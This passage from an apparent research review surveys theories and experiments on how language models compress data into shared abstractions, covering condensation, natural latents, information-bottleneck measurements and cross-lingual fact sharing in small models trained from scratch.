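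For narrower latents, only the whole collections have to match, not the individual latents. Two people could each encode a word as a topic (animal or tool) plus a word bit. One could use 0 for "cat" and "hammer" and 1 for "dog" and "saw", while the other uses 0 for "cat" and "saw" and 1 for "dog" and "hammer". Both codes identify all four words, but translating a word bit from one code to the other requires knowing the topic. So two models could share a broad abstraction while their narrow features look unrelated when compared one at a time.

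Most data is less tidy. Suppose the animals are "cat" and "crane" and the tools are "hammer" and "crane". A query about one token still takes two bits, one for the topic and one for the word, but the token carries only 1.5 bits of information because "crane" doesn't reveal the topic. The excess is 0.5 bits for one token, 0.25 for two and 0.125 for three, since the topic stays unclear only if every token is "crane". A representation can therefore be close to ideal for large groups of observations even when it is wasteful for single ones.

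Eisenstat's objectivity theorem covers approximate cases like this. It limits how much uncertainty can remain about latents in one model once we know a suitable group of latents in another. The group may have to include latents with neighbouring scopes, because an imperfect condensation may put some of the information there. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) cites this as Theorem 6.8, although at least one other account numbers it 5.8, apparently from a different version of the paper.

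The theorem is informative only if the limit is small. Eisenstat proposes a set of conditions, under the name almost perfect condensation, that would keep it small:

- size: the number of latents involved stays within a limit;
- reconstruction: any large enough group of given variables from a latent's scope nearly determines that latent;
- Markov: two families of latents are nearly independent once we know the latents they share, provided that each family includes every latent broader than its members.

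A low conditioned score implies the reconstruction and Markov conditions, but not the size condition.

If two models of the same data meet these conditions, each latent in one is nearly a function of a few latents in the other. The latents pair off one to one only if they are also well separated, meaning that no two have almost the same scope. Eisenstat describes these results informally, without full proofs.

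One example that meets the conditions is a bag of dice with unknown biases, where each observation is the sum of rolls of two dice. The biases are the shared latents. The conditions hold if each die contributes to enough observations and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones. Eisenstat calls such examples artificial and lists finding better ones as an open problem.

Pictures show why this is hard. A good representation might have one latent for the position and rough shape of a tree and another for a single branch. The tree latent needs the pixels around the branch, because we can't be sure of the tree's shape without them. But to keep the two latents separate, we must be able to recover the tree latent without those pixels. The conflict disappears if the tree is much larger than its branches, but many things have parts at every scale. Text probably has the same problem, since broad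 topics contain slightly narrower ones.

Even then, weaker agreement may be possible. In a random walk, where each position is one random step from the last, two people can summarise the walk by each recording its position at a different set of times. Their variables don't match one to one, but a few variables from one summary give a good estimate of each variable in the other.

### Data without a perfect condensation

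Demski notes that some data has no perfect condensation, or even an approximate one. Suppose tokens 1 and 2 are independent fair coin flips and token 3 records whether they match. Together, the three tokens contain only 2 bits, because any two of them determine the third. But any two are independent, so they have no information in common that could be recovered from either one alone. A perfect condensation therefore couldn't have any shared latents. It would need a separate bit for each token, and a query about all three would take 3 bits instead of 2.

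Modular addition has the same structure, with two random numbers and their sum in place of the three tokens. The addition rule is clearly an abstraction that many problems share, but within one addition problem it is not a latent variable, because it never varies. Demski makes a similar point about a coin with an unknown bias. The bias is a latent shared by all the flips, but if we already knew it, it would be background knowledge that no latent needed to represent.

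Which latents count as shared depends on which variables are taken as given. If the given variables are the tokens of one passage, the latents are things that differ between passages, such as the topic or the language, and a model would have to infer them in its activations. If the given variables are whole training documents, a fact about the world can also be a latent. A learner that has read nothing doesn't know which city is the capital of France, and every document that mentions the capital provides evidence about it. Concepts that connect distant training data fit the second setup better, and a trained model would presumably store such facts in its weights.

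A training set is a single collection of documents, so a version of the theory for particular data may suit it better than one about probabilities. In algorithmic condensation, strings replace random variables, and string length replaces entropy. Gillen's *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* gives the example of an image of two red squares on a black background. Ideally, one string describes red squares in general, a separate string for each square gives its details, and a top string specifies how to put the image together. To generate a single pixel of a square, the program needs the top string, the general description and the string for that square, which is a lot of information for one pixel. The same three strings generate the whole square, so its score is nearly ideal.

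This version handles very small pieces of information badly. If 70% of the bits in a random sequence are 1s, each bit carries about 0.88 bits of information, but no string can be shorter than one bit, so recording the 70% doesn't shorten the string for any single bit. Gillen mentions a possible fix by Eisenstat, in which the top string assigns probabilities to the other strings, and each of those is scored by the negative logarithm of its probability instead of its length.

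Demski also has doubts about the information-desk model itself. It ignores how much computation an answer takes, and it treats a request for two capitals as two questions, although the request could equally count as one longer question. And if the top notebook could list which other notebooks the clerk should fetch, the best library would have a separate compressed answer for every question and no shared abstractions. Penalising storage as well would favour sharing again. Leaving storage out is a serious limitation when applying the theory to neural networks, because a model with limited capacity has to use storage sparingly.

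### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell start from a translation problem in which Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. The question is when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he chose.

They call a latent natural if it meets two conditions:

- mediation: once we know the latent, the observations are independent, so it accounts for everything they have in common;
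- redundancy: each observation on its own determines the latent.

In the original three-token example, the topic meets both conditions, mediation and redundancy. The topic together with the exact first word meets only the mediation condition, because you can't tell from token 2 whether token 1 was "cat" or "dog". A constant meets only the redundancy condition, because it doesn't account for why the tokens go together.

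Their main theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. Information that X₁ and X₂ each reveal is shared between them, and the mediating latent must contain everything they share. A natural latent is therefore the smallest latent that mediates and the largest that is redundant, and any two natural latents over the same observations determine each other.

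If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, Bob's determines Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because once X₁ is known, X₂ gives no further information about X₁. He could equally use X₂. For Bob's latent to determine Alice's in both cases, each observation must determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition.

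An exact natural latent exists only if the observations obey some exact constraint and are otherwise independent. Approximate natural latents are more common. In a container of gas at equilibrium, measuring any moderately large region gives almost the same temperature, and the detailed states of distant regions are nearly independent once we know that temperature. We learn little about a die's bias from one roll, but two batches of 500 rolls will give nearly the same estimate, so the bias is an approximate natural latent over the two batches.

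The theorems still hold in weaker form when the conditions are only approximately true. In one worked example, a coin with unknown bias is flipped in two batches of 1,000, and the goal is to determine whether heads or tails were in the majority in the first batch. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves no more than about 0.12 bits.

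Natural latents correspond to an especially simple type of condensation. We can turn a natural latent into a condensation by making it the only shared latent and storing each observation separately below it. If the natural latent is approximate, the condensation is too, with at most about twice the error. Conversely, combining all the latents in a condensation that contribute to more than one observation gives a weaker kind of natural latent, which can be recovered from all but one of the observations but not always from a single one.

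Condensation can also describe data where no single natural latent exists. Suppose four tokens share a topic, and tokens 1 and 2 also share a subtopic, such as pets. A latent that explains everything the tokens have in common must include the subtopic, but tokens 3 and 4 don't reveal it. A condensation can store the topic at scope {1, 2, 3, 4} and the subtopic at scope {1, 2}. Condensation therefore fits language better, because different groups of documents depend on different facts.

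### From the theorems to trained networks

These theorems guarantee agreement only in the sense that some function, however complicated, takes Bob's latent to Alice's. If Bob stores only the first word, his latent determines the topic, because "cat" can only be an animal, but he has no separate variable for the topic. The theorems therefore do not guarantee that a network has a direction for the shared variable in its activations, or that its later layers use it. Condensation does require a separate variable, and Bob's representation would score badly under it, but ordinary training does not minimise the conditioned score.

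Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect natural latents inside trained systems. A natural latent is the smallest variable that carries everything one part of the data can reveal about another. A system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel may therefore use natural latents as intermediate steps. Systems that must cope with missing or unreliable inputs may also track them, because any one input is enough to recover them. Both expectations are plausible, but Wentworth and Lorell don't prove either, and whether separately trained models agree in practice is an empirical question.

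Neither theory provides an algorithm for finding good latents or a proof that trained networks meet its conditions. Applying condensation to a network requires getting candidate latents by other means and then working out their scopes.

### Computing the score on activations

The first known attempt to do this, in 2026, began with a four-layer transformer trained on the three-token data. A weighted sum of its activations recovered the topic with perfect accuracy. The topic's scope depended on how scope was defined. It was {1, 2, 3}, as in the correct representation, when defined as the tokens the feature correlates with. It would be {2, 3}, as in the misfiled one, if defined as the predictions that get worse when the feature is deleted. All three tokens share the topic, but the model has to predict the first before it has seen anything that reveals the topic. The remaining experiments used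 the correlation definition.

One experiment compared three ways of extracting features from 50,000 short sequences: a sparse autoencoder, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and random directions as a control. It turned each feature into an on/off variable by choosing a threshold, estimated the feature's scope, and kept the most informative features. It then measured how many bits these features saved compared with the trivial representation, which stores every token separately.

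One dataset had seven planted on/off variables arranged as a tree. One variable affected all eight tokens, two each affected half of them, and four each affected an adjacent pair. Each variable was on 15% of the time. The sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way from the trivial score to the ideal one, and did best when its features were also on 15% of the time. PCA and the random directions did much worse.

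On eight-word openings of children's stories, the autoencoder again beat PCA, and PCA beat the random directions. This held in both a small transformer and GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, though the gaps were smaller than on the planted data. The autoencoder's top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a", so it carries information about almost every word in the opening. The top PCA feature only indicated whether the last word was a function word, such as "the" or "to".

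PCA clearly performed best on an induction task, in which a model must continue a repeated pattern. Each prompt had five random words followed by the first word again, and the right continuation was the second word. GPT-2 small got this right 75% of the time. The shared variable is the identity of the first word, with scope {1, 6}. Since there were 50 possible words, it contains 5.6 bits.

Each method could use only four on/off features to capture this variable. The autoencoder's best features each responded to one word, such as "gym" or "pen", so each was on for only 2% of prompts. Four such features together carry about 0.56 bits, because they are usually all off. The PCA features were each on for about 20% of prompts. Four of these can carry up to 2.9 bits if they are independent, although none identifies a particular word. With only 8 possible words, four one-word features would carry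 2 of the 3 available bits, and PCA's lead did shrink in that case.

The experimenter interpreted this as another case of an autoencoder splitting one variable into narrow features. That description is fair, but the low score depends heavily on the limit of four features. Fifty one-word features together identify the first word exactly, and condensation treats latents with the same scope as a single variable, so the theory would give no reason to prefer PCA if all fifty were included. The result mainly shows that rare on/off features are an inefficient way to summarise a choice among many options.

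On random 12-token passages from the web, every method scored within about 0.1 bits of the trivial representation. The given variables were token positions, and the fifth token of a random passage has no particular relation to the ninth, so this result doesn't show that web text lacks shared abstractions. Story openings have a more regular structure, so their positions do share information. Phrases or whole documents might be better given variables, but the number of possible scopes doubles with each variable added, from 255 for eight variables to about a quadrillion for 50.

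The method also involved many other choices, including how much weight to give each query. Changing these choices did not affect how the three methods ranked on each task, but it did affect the size of the savings.

These experiments used the score to rank methods of extracting features, but did not test the agreement theorem. Testing it would require obtaining two representations separately, confirming that both score well, and checking that their latents determine each other. The poor overlap between sparse autoencoders retrained from different random starts does not by itself contradict the theorem, because the theorem applies only to representations with good scores, and even then it matches collections of latents rather than individual ones.

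## Measurements of compression in trained language models

The condensation score applies to a few chosen features. Other researchers have tried to measure compression across a whole model by estimating how much information its activations retain about the text it is processing. This differs from description length, because a model with a very long description can have activations that retain only a little information about each input.

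### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby and two colleagues proposed the information bottleneck around 2000 as a definition of ideal forgetting. A system turns an input X into a representation Z and uses Z to predict a target Y. The best representation minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another. The first term measures how much information Z retains about the input, the second measures how much it contains about the target, and β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

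Suppose the input is "cat", "dog", "hammer" or "saw", all equally likely, and the next word is "breathes" after an animal and "rusts" after a tool. A representation that stores the exact word carries 2 bits of information about the input and 1 bit about the next word. One that stores only "animal" or "tool" carries 1 bit about each. The score is the information about the input minus β times the information about the next word, and lower is better. With β = 2, the first representation scores 2 − 2 = 0 and the second scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the second is better. With β = 0.5, storing nothing is best.

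A representation Z that depends only on the input X can't contain more information about the target than about X. A representation reaches this limit when everything it retains about the input also helps to predict the target, as "animal" or "tool" does.

In 2015, Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky predicted that deep networks would approach the ideal in two phases. The layers would first gain information about the target in a fitting phase. Once the training error had levelled off, a compression phase would begin, in which they lost information about the input that didn't help predict the target.

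Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in 2017 in small networks trained on an artificial classification task, but *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) attributes the second phase, compression, to activation functions that flatten out at both ends, such as tanh. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that networks with other activation functions could generalise well without compression. Using better estimators, *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) found compression even without activation functions that flatten out at both ends. However, the amount varied widely between random initialisations, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation.

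### Estimating information in a large model

That dispute concerned small networks. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in language models with up to 32 billion parameters. Earlier methods divided each dimension of a layer into bins, which takes far too much memory at this scale, so they used a cheaper estimate that works as follows:

- Scale every activation to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
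- Choose 100 random directions. Give each activation 100 shares that add up to 1, with larger shares for the directions it lies closest to.
- Average the shares over all activations in a layer and compute the entropy of the result. Divide by the highest possible entropy, so that the value lies between 0 and 1, and average over the layers.
- Repeat this using only the activations for one token, such as every occurrence of "bank", and average over tokens. The drop in entropy is the estimate of I(X;Z).

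For example, suppose there were four directions and each activation belonged entirely to one of them. If all the activations together were spread evenly over the four, the entropy would be 2 bits, or 1 after scaling. If the activations for each token were spread evenly over two, the entropy for each token would be 1 bit, or 0.5 after scaling. The estimate of I(X;Z) would be the difference between the two scaled entropies, 0.5.

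Ideally, X would be all the preceding text, but most long passages occur only once, so there is nothing to average over. Conklin and colleagues therefore used only the last one, two, three or four tokens as X. They defined Y the same way from the tokens that follow, because an activation at one position also affects predictions at later positions. The text was 10,000 samples from C4, a large collection of web pages.

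They call the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) the optimality of a model's compression. In the example with animals and tools, the ratio is 1/2 for the exact word and 1 for the category. A ratio near 1 means the model retains about as much information about the coming text as about the preceding text.

Shortening the context weakens this interpretation in two ways. An activation depends on all the earlier text, so it could contain more information about the next token than about the current one, and the ratio could exceed 1. The ratio also tends towards 1 when the token sequences are rare. If every four-token sequence in the sample occurred only once, grouping the activations by what came before or by what came after would give the same result, whatever the model had learned. Conklin and colleagues treat their four-token estimates as noisy for lack of data, and some of these estimates cross the supposed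 limit. But the rarity of longer sequences may also explain part of their finding that models look closer to optimal with longer contexts.

### Expansion, then compression

The main subject was OLMo2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. Early in training, its activations gained information about the coming tokens. As the loss began to level off, they began losing information about the input, and the ratio rose slowly for most of the remaining training. When the context was a single token, the model lost information about the input but kept its information about the output, whereas with three or four tokens it lost some of both. The general pattern was the same on two other datasets and with 50 random directions instead of 100.

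By this measure, the two phases occur in at least one large transformer. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo2 showed them too. At the end of training, 75 models from various developers were also close to the limit.

The version with 1 billion parameters went through the expansion, but then its ratio fluctuated and slowly moved away from the limit. SmolLM2, a family of models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, also did not get as close to the limit as the larger OLMo2 models.

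This fits poorly with the argument that limited capacity forces models to share information. By that argument, the smallest models should compress the most, because they have the least capacity.

One possible explanation is that capacity limits what a model can store in its weights, while the measurements concern what its activations retain about the current text. Since layers only add to a token's vector, the token's identity stays there unless later layers cancel or outweigh it. Retaining it takes little computation, but working out which details of the input no longer matter may take a lot. A small model could therefore have less room to store information in its weights and still discard less of its input.

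Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of parameters to compress data of a given complexity. Their results for the Pythia models, which were trained on about 7.5% as much text as OLMo2, fit this idea. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter one was still expanding late in training. So 7 billion parameters is not a general threshold for compression, and the amount of training data matters as well as model size.

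### A different measure of compression

The result for small models also depends on how one measures compression. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, used effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions along which activations vary. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i, the effective rank is

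exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Two directions with half the variance each give an effective rank of 2. If one has 90% of the variance and the other 10%, the effective rank is about 1.4.

In OLMo2 and Pythia models, effective rank collapsed at the very start of training, grew two- to threefold, and then shrank again. This happened in models with fewer than 1 billion parameters as well as in larger ones, so small models do compress by this measure. Effective rank can disagree with a measure of how much information a model retains about its input, because the variance may become concentrated in a few directions without the model losing any of that information.

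During the expansion, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text. That match stopped improving at about the time the contraction began, and most of the improvement on trivia questions came afterwards. This timing is consistent with models learning local word patterns first and something more general later, but Li and colleagues point out that it is only a correlation.

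A further experiment makes it hard to interpret the contraction as the formation of concepts. Li and colleagues trained a very simple linear classifier and saw the same sequence of expansion and contraction when some labels were more common than others and the network had fewer dimensions than labels. When they removed either condition, the contraction disappeared. Language models meet both conditions. Since the classifier had no facts or entities that distant examples could share, these conditions are enough to produce the pattern.

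The directions with the most variance also mattered little. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters answered 83.8% of a set of science questions correctly. Without the ten directions with the most variance in its activations, it answered 84.9% correctly, and with only those ten, it answered 22.5%.

Low entropy can have other mechanical causes. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano et al., 2026) connects the compression in middle layers to attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of a model's attention regardless of their meaning.

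### Compression and performance

Conklin and colleagues also compared their measurements with the average scores of 47 models on six benchmarks, which test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and the ability to follow instructions.

| Measurement | Correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Information about the input | −0.38 |
| Information about the output | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Ratio of output to input information | 0.52 |
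| Information about human preferences | 0.76 |

Preference information has the strongest correlation with benchmark scores, 0.76. It is an estimate of how much a model's activations reveal about which of two answers to a prompt raters preferred and which they rejected. It measures one distinction that a model retains and doesn't measure how much the model discards. The correlation isn't surprising, because the preferred answers were often the more correct ones, and a model that can tell right answers from wrong ones should do well on tests.

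The relevant result for compression is therefore the ratio's correlation of 0.52, which is moderate and comes from models that differ in many other ways, including their training data. The ratio did not predict how well models follow instructions, with a correlation of 0.07.

*Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* provides more direct evidence because it changed the training. Its algorithm switches between improving predictions and reducing the entropy of the activations. In GPT-2, this halved the entropy and improved the loss by 4.8%. So making activations more compact does not have to make predictions worse, and may improve them. But the entropy term does not specify which distinctions the model should drop, or whether different parts of the data should share those it keeps.

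### Comparing categories with human ones

If compression produced concepts, we might expect some of them to resemble human categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,049 items from psychology experiments of the 1970s. The items belonged to 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and fruit. People in the experiments had rated how typical each item was of its category; a robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

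One study of more than 40 models grouped items by their activations in each model, using k-means, an algorithm that looks for compact clusters. It compared the clusters with human categories on a score where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. The score averaged about 0.55 across models, using each model's best layer. Larger models were not systematically better in English. BERT-large, an older model that reads text in both directions, scored 0.60 with only 340 million parameters.

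That is fair agreement, though it depends on choosing the best layer. For the input layer, the main text gives an average of about 0.45, but a table in the appendix gives values of only 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and below 0.05 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Across 57 checkpoints of an earlier OLMo model, agreement with human categories reached about 80% of its final value within the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. It then improved slowly, while the layer with the highest agreement moved from the 29th to the 23rd. The model had thus mostly formed broad categories before this slower reorganisation.

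Agreement about typicality was much weaker. Shani and colleagues measured how closely an item's vector aligned in direction with the vector for its category name, and compared this with the human ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models. Word2Vec, a simple method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.35 to 0.44.

The method may partly explain these weak correlations. A model could store typicality along a separate direction, or compute it only when a question requires it, and the angle between "robin" and "bird" would not reveal it in either case.

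### Are human categories inefficient?

Shani and colleagues also concluded that models compress categories more than people do. They scored each way of grouping the items with

L = I(X;C) + β × distortion

In this formula, I(X;C) measures, in bits, how much knowing an item's group narrows down which item it is. For sixteen items, four equal groups give 2 bits and a single group gives none. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. With β = 1, the models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories, meaning a better balance of the two terms.

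But the comparison strongly favours the models. K-means searches for the groups with the least distortion, and the distances come from the model's own activations. For the same number of groups, human categories could hardly have lower distortion, even if they were excellent at compressing what matters to people. The result shows that human categories don't exactly match the clusters in a model's vectors, but not that they are inefficient in general. The score also had no significant correlation with performance on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, in 13 models.

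Research on how languages name things suggests the opposite. Having more colour words makes a vocabulary more precise but also more complex. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, found that the colour vocabularies of many languages are nearly as accurate as they could be for their level of complexity. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extended this work to household containers and animals, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists similar results for pronouns and grammatical markers such as tense.

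The two lines of research disagree partly because a category's efficiency depends on what it is for, and they measure efficiency against different targets. The colour studies measure how well a word conveys the colour a speaker has in mind. Shani and colleagues had no such target, so they used closeness within the model's activations as a substitute.

Language models can also produce efficient colour categories. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, found that larger, instruction-tuned models tend to name colours more efficiently and more like English speakers. They then gave models random colour vocabularies and had each round learn from the last. The vocabularies became more efficient, as they do in similar experiments with people, but most models ended up with very simple ones. Only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the full range found in human languages.

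### Abstract words

Abstract words are a harder test, because nobody can point to justice or availability. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) gave 21 models the same instructions as people in earlier studies, which were to list properties or situations that came to mind for such words. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into types, such as sensory experience, emotion, social life and verbal association, and checked whether models and people used each type for the same words.

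In another test, the models rated words directly on 14 dimensions, including colour, emotion and morality. The human ceiling in the table is the estimated correlation between two separate groups of people.

| Task | Best model | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| List properties of 293 abstract nouns | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| List properties of 235 abstract words | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions | 0.76 | 0.87 |

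When listing properties, the models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned emotions and inner states less often. Larger models were reliably closer to people on the rating task, but not on the property-listing task.

The difference between the tasks matters more than the low figure of 0.38. Models can evidently judge how strongly a word relates to emotion, but when answering freely, they don't use this information the way people do. A researcher who saw only the first task might wrongly conclude that the models lacked the information. Some of the gap also comes from post-training, since models without it were moderately closer to people.

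The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, so they may share a way of organising abstract words that differs from ours. Low agreement with people is weak evidence that the models lack concepts in the sense used here, because a single variable can connect distant data without matching any human category.

### What compression leaves undecided

In the essay *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, which accompanies the study of OLMo2, Conklin argues that compression also organises the information it keeps. When a system discards details that don't affect its predictions, things that play the same role end up close together, as "cat" and "dog" do in the example with animals and tools.

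However, the bottleneck only merges inputs that predict the same output, and translations usually don't. Suppose the input is "dog", "cat", "chien" or "chat", and the next word is "barks", "meows", "aboie" or "miaule", respectively. The representation has to retain both bits about the input because each continuation is different. One model could have one variable for the language and another for the animal, which it uses in both languages. A second model could have four unrelated detectors, one per word. Both have 2 bits about the input and 2 bits about the output, a perfect ratio of 1, but only the first uses the same animal variable for "dog" and "chien".

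The practical estimate uses angles between activations, so it might give these two models slightly different values, but it doesn't check whether "dog" and "chien" have anything in common. It also covers at most four tokens of context, while many abstractions that connect distant documents, such as a topic or a rule, depend on much longer passages.

Memorisation also complicates these measurements. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) separates it from generalisation in an artificial language with about 2 million valid strings of six tokens. A model that assigns equal probability to each of the 60 tokens in the vocabulary needs 35.4 bits per string, and one that has learned the grammar perfectly needs 20.9. If a model needs fewer than 20.9 bits for a string it saw in training, it must have memorised something about that string. This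 method measures the compression of text, not activations, and requires the true grammar, which nobody knows for web text.

The method of Conklin and colleagues could get closer to the question if a researcher used each passage's meaning and language as labels instead of tokens. If translations share an encoding, then once we know a passage's meaning, knowing its language should add little information about the activations. A low value for this added information would be evidence of invariance, at least on average, but it would not show that several tasks use the shared encoding.

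## Small models trained from scratch

Nobody knows exactly which facts a large model's training text repeats, or in which languages, so when the model answers a question in French, it is hard to tell whether the answer depends on something it learned from English text. Researchers can avoid this problem by training models from scratch on data they designed. They divide the data into two parts and decide which facts appear in both, which appear in only one, and which words the parts have in common. If a model then answers a question in one part using a fact that appeared only in the other, something in the model must connect the two. Small models also take little enough compute that researchers can train dozens of versions that differ in a single respect and find out what causes this connection. The drawback is that the data is far simpler than real text.

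### Facts in two invented languages

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) used two invented languages to teach small transformers the years and cities in which fictional people were born and died. Most of the models had six layers and about 2 million parameters. Each language was a set of templates made of random words. For example, "1922 cel 117 Aubrey Griffin top Barcel Portland" gives Portland as Griffin's birthplace in one language, and "Luke Dunn hat Aust meet V from Wh Edmonton" gives Edmonton as Dunn's in the other. Names, cities and years are written the same way in both languages, but the templates have no words in common.

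Some facts, called parallel, appeared during training in every template of both languages. Each of the other facts appeared in only some templates of one language, so the researchers could test it with a left-out template from that language or a template from the other language. They varied the share of parallel facts from 0 to 30% while keeping the training set the same size.

Recall within a language was above 99% in all of these models, but recall across languages ranged from 40% to 100%. Good recall in one language is therefore weak evidence that a model can use the same fact in the other. One model recalled years perfectly across languages, but not cities.

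### The unification score

To see what went on inside the models, Blum and colleagues looked at the last token before the answer, such as "in" in "Alice Brown was born in". They joined the activations from all layers at that token into one long vector. For facts that the model had seen in both languages, they then computed a language unification score:

average similarity between languages / average similarity within a language

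Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose two templates from the same language give vectors with a cosine of 0.9, and templates from different languages give 0.6. The score is then 0.67. A score of 1 means that changing the language makes no more difference than changing the template. (One sentence in the paper describes the baseline as different facts in the same language, but the formula uses the same fact.)

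Across models, the score correlated at 0.97 with recall between languages. A second version, which used gradients instead of activations, correlated at 0.94. An example's gradient specifies how learning it would change each parameter, so learning either of two examples with similar gradients changes the parameters in much the same way. For picking the best of many training runs, the score was about as useful as a small test set of questions in the other language.

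These correlations are very high, but the share of parallel facts also correlated strongly with recall, so it could be driving both the score and recall. An untrained network also scores about 1, because random weights don't separate the languages. Blum and colleagues therefore multiplied the score by recall within a language when choosing between checkpoints. The score measures invariance but not specificity. It also doesn't test causal use, since nobody changed the activations to see whether the answers would change.

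Early on, a model with 8% parallel facts went through a phase in which vectors were more similar when they shared a language than when they shared an answer. A model trained on the same set of facts, but with 30% of them parallel, skipped this phase and ended with perfect recall across languages.

### Why the languages separate

Blum and colleagues explain the separation by the order in which a model learns. Before it can recall individual facts, it can lower its loss by guessing answers that are common in the current language. Spanish text, for example, mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does. Suppose there are only two cities, and one is the answer 80% of the time in Spanish and the other 80% of the time in German. A model that has learned to recognise only the language can then get the city right 80% of the time instead of 50%. If the language predicts the answer this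 well (informativeness) and is also easy to recognise (extractability), the model learns to represent it before it learns the facts, and the facts end up in separate encodings.

To test informativeness, the researchers started with data in which some answers were more common in one language than in the other by chance. They then added the same new events in one of two ways. In the balanced version, they evened out how often each answer appeared in the two languages. In the imbalanced version, they added each event to whichever language already had more of its answer. Recall across languages was consistently worst in the imbalanced version. Balancing helped even without any parallel facts, so a model can connect two languages without ever seeing the same fact in both.

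Informativeness may also explain why one model shared years but not cities. There were 100 cities but only 20 birth years and 30 death years, so each city appeared less often, which leaves more room for chance imbalances between the languages.

To vary extractability, the researchers changed how they split the text into tokens. Normally each word was one token, so the model could recognise the language from any single template word. When each character was a token, the model had to combine many tokens to recognise the language, and recall across languages improved. Changing the tokens could have had other effects, so the researchers also trained character-based models on data with one language in lower case and the other in capitals. This made the language easy to recognise again, and recall fell.

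Adding more templates also helped, but ten times as many events or ten times as much training did not. Varying the weight decay between 0 and 0.4 made little difference, which counts against the idea that penalizing large weights produces sharing, at least in this setting.

Models with a tenth as many parameters, or ten times as many, also behaved similarly. That is weaker evidence against the argument from limited capacity, because all of these models had enough capacity to store the answers. One dataset had 2,000 events, each with a year and a city, and its answers amount to about 23,000 bits. Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter in their own small transformers. At that rate, even a model with 200,000 parameters could store about 157,000 bits, several times what the answers require.

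Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found a similar race in models that generate images. They trained the models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. The models learned colour faster when the colours contrasted more, and size faster when the sizes differed more. If size was the more obvious difference, a model first produced circles of the right size in the wrong colour, and later switched quite suddenly to the right combination. The researchers could produce small blue circles by adjusting the model's internal variables some time before prompts could elicit them. A failed prompt therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, and the same may be true of a wrong answer to a question in the other language.

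Blum and colleagues also looked for signs of extractability in four open language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The models' answers were more consistent with their English answers in languages whose vocabulary overlapped more with English, with an average correlation of 0.69. However, overlap explained almost none of the variation when the source language was Japanese or Chinese, and these results are much weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

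### Two copies of English

Names and answers are identical in both invented languages, an advantage that many real ones lack. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) used a similar design without this advantage, though their models, with 360 million and 7 billion parameters, were not small. They trained each model from scratch on web text in two languages and mixed in 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Different groups of facts appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language.

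The researchers then fitted a straight-line model of accuracy on multiple-choice questions in language A:

accuracy = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

The ratio β_B/β_A measures how useful it is to see a fact once in the other language, relative to seeing it once in the language of the question. At 100%, the two are equally useful. A model that learns all facts better doesn't automatically score higher, because the score is a ratio.

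For English and Arabic, the average over both directions was 0.9% in the smaller model and 5.9% in the larger one. Even in the larger model, it took about 17 exposures in one language to match one in the other. For English and Russian, the figure was 1.9% in the smaller model.

These languages differ in many ways, so Gaber and colleagues also trained models on two copies of ordinary English. The second copy used a separate set of token numbers, so the model had no indication that "dog" in one copy was "dog" in the other. The score was −2.6% in the smaller model and −1.5% in the larger one, both effectively zero. It was still zero when the two copies contained the same documents.

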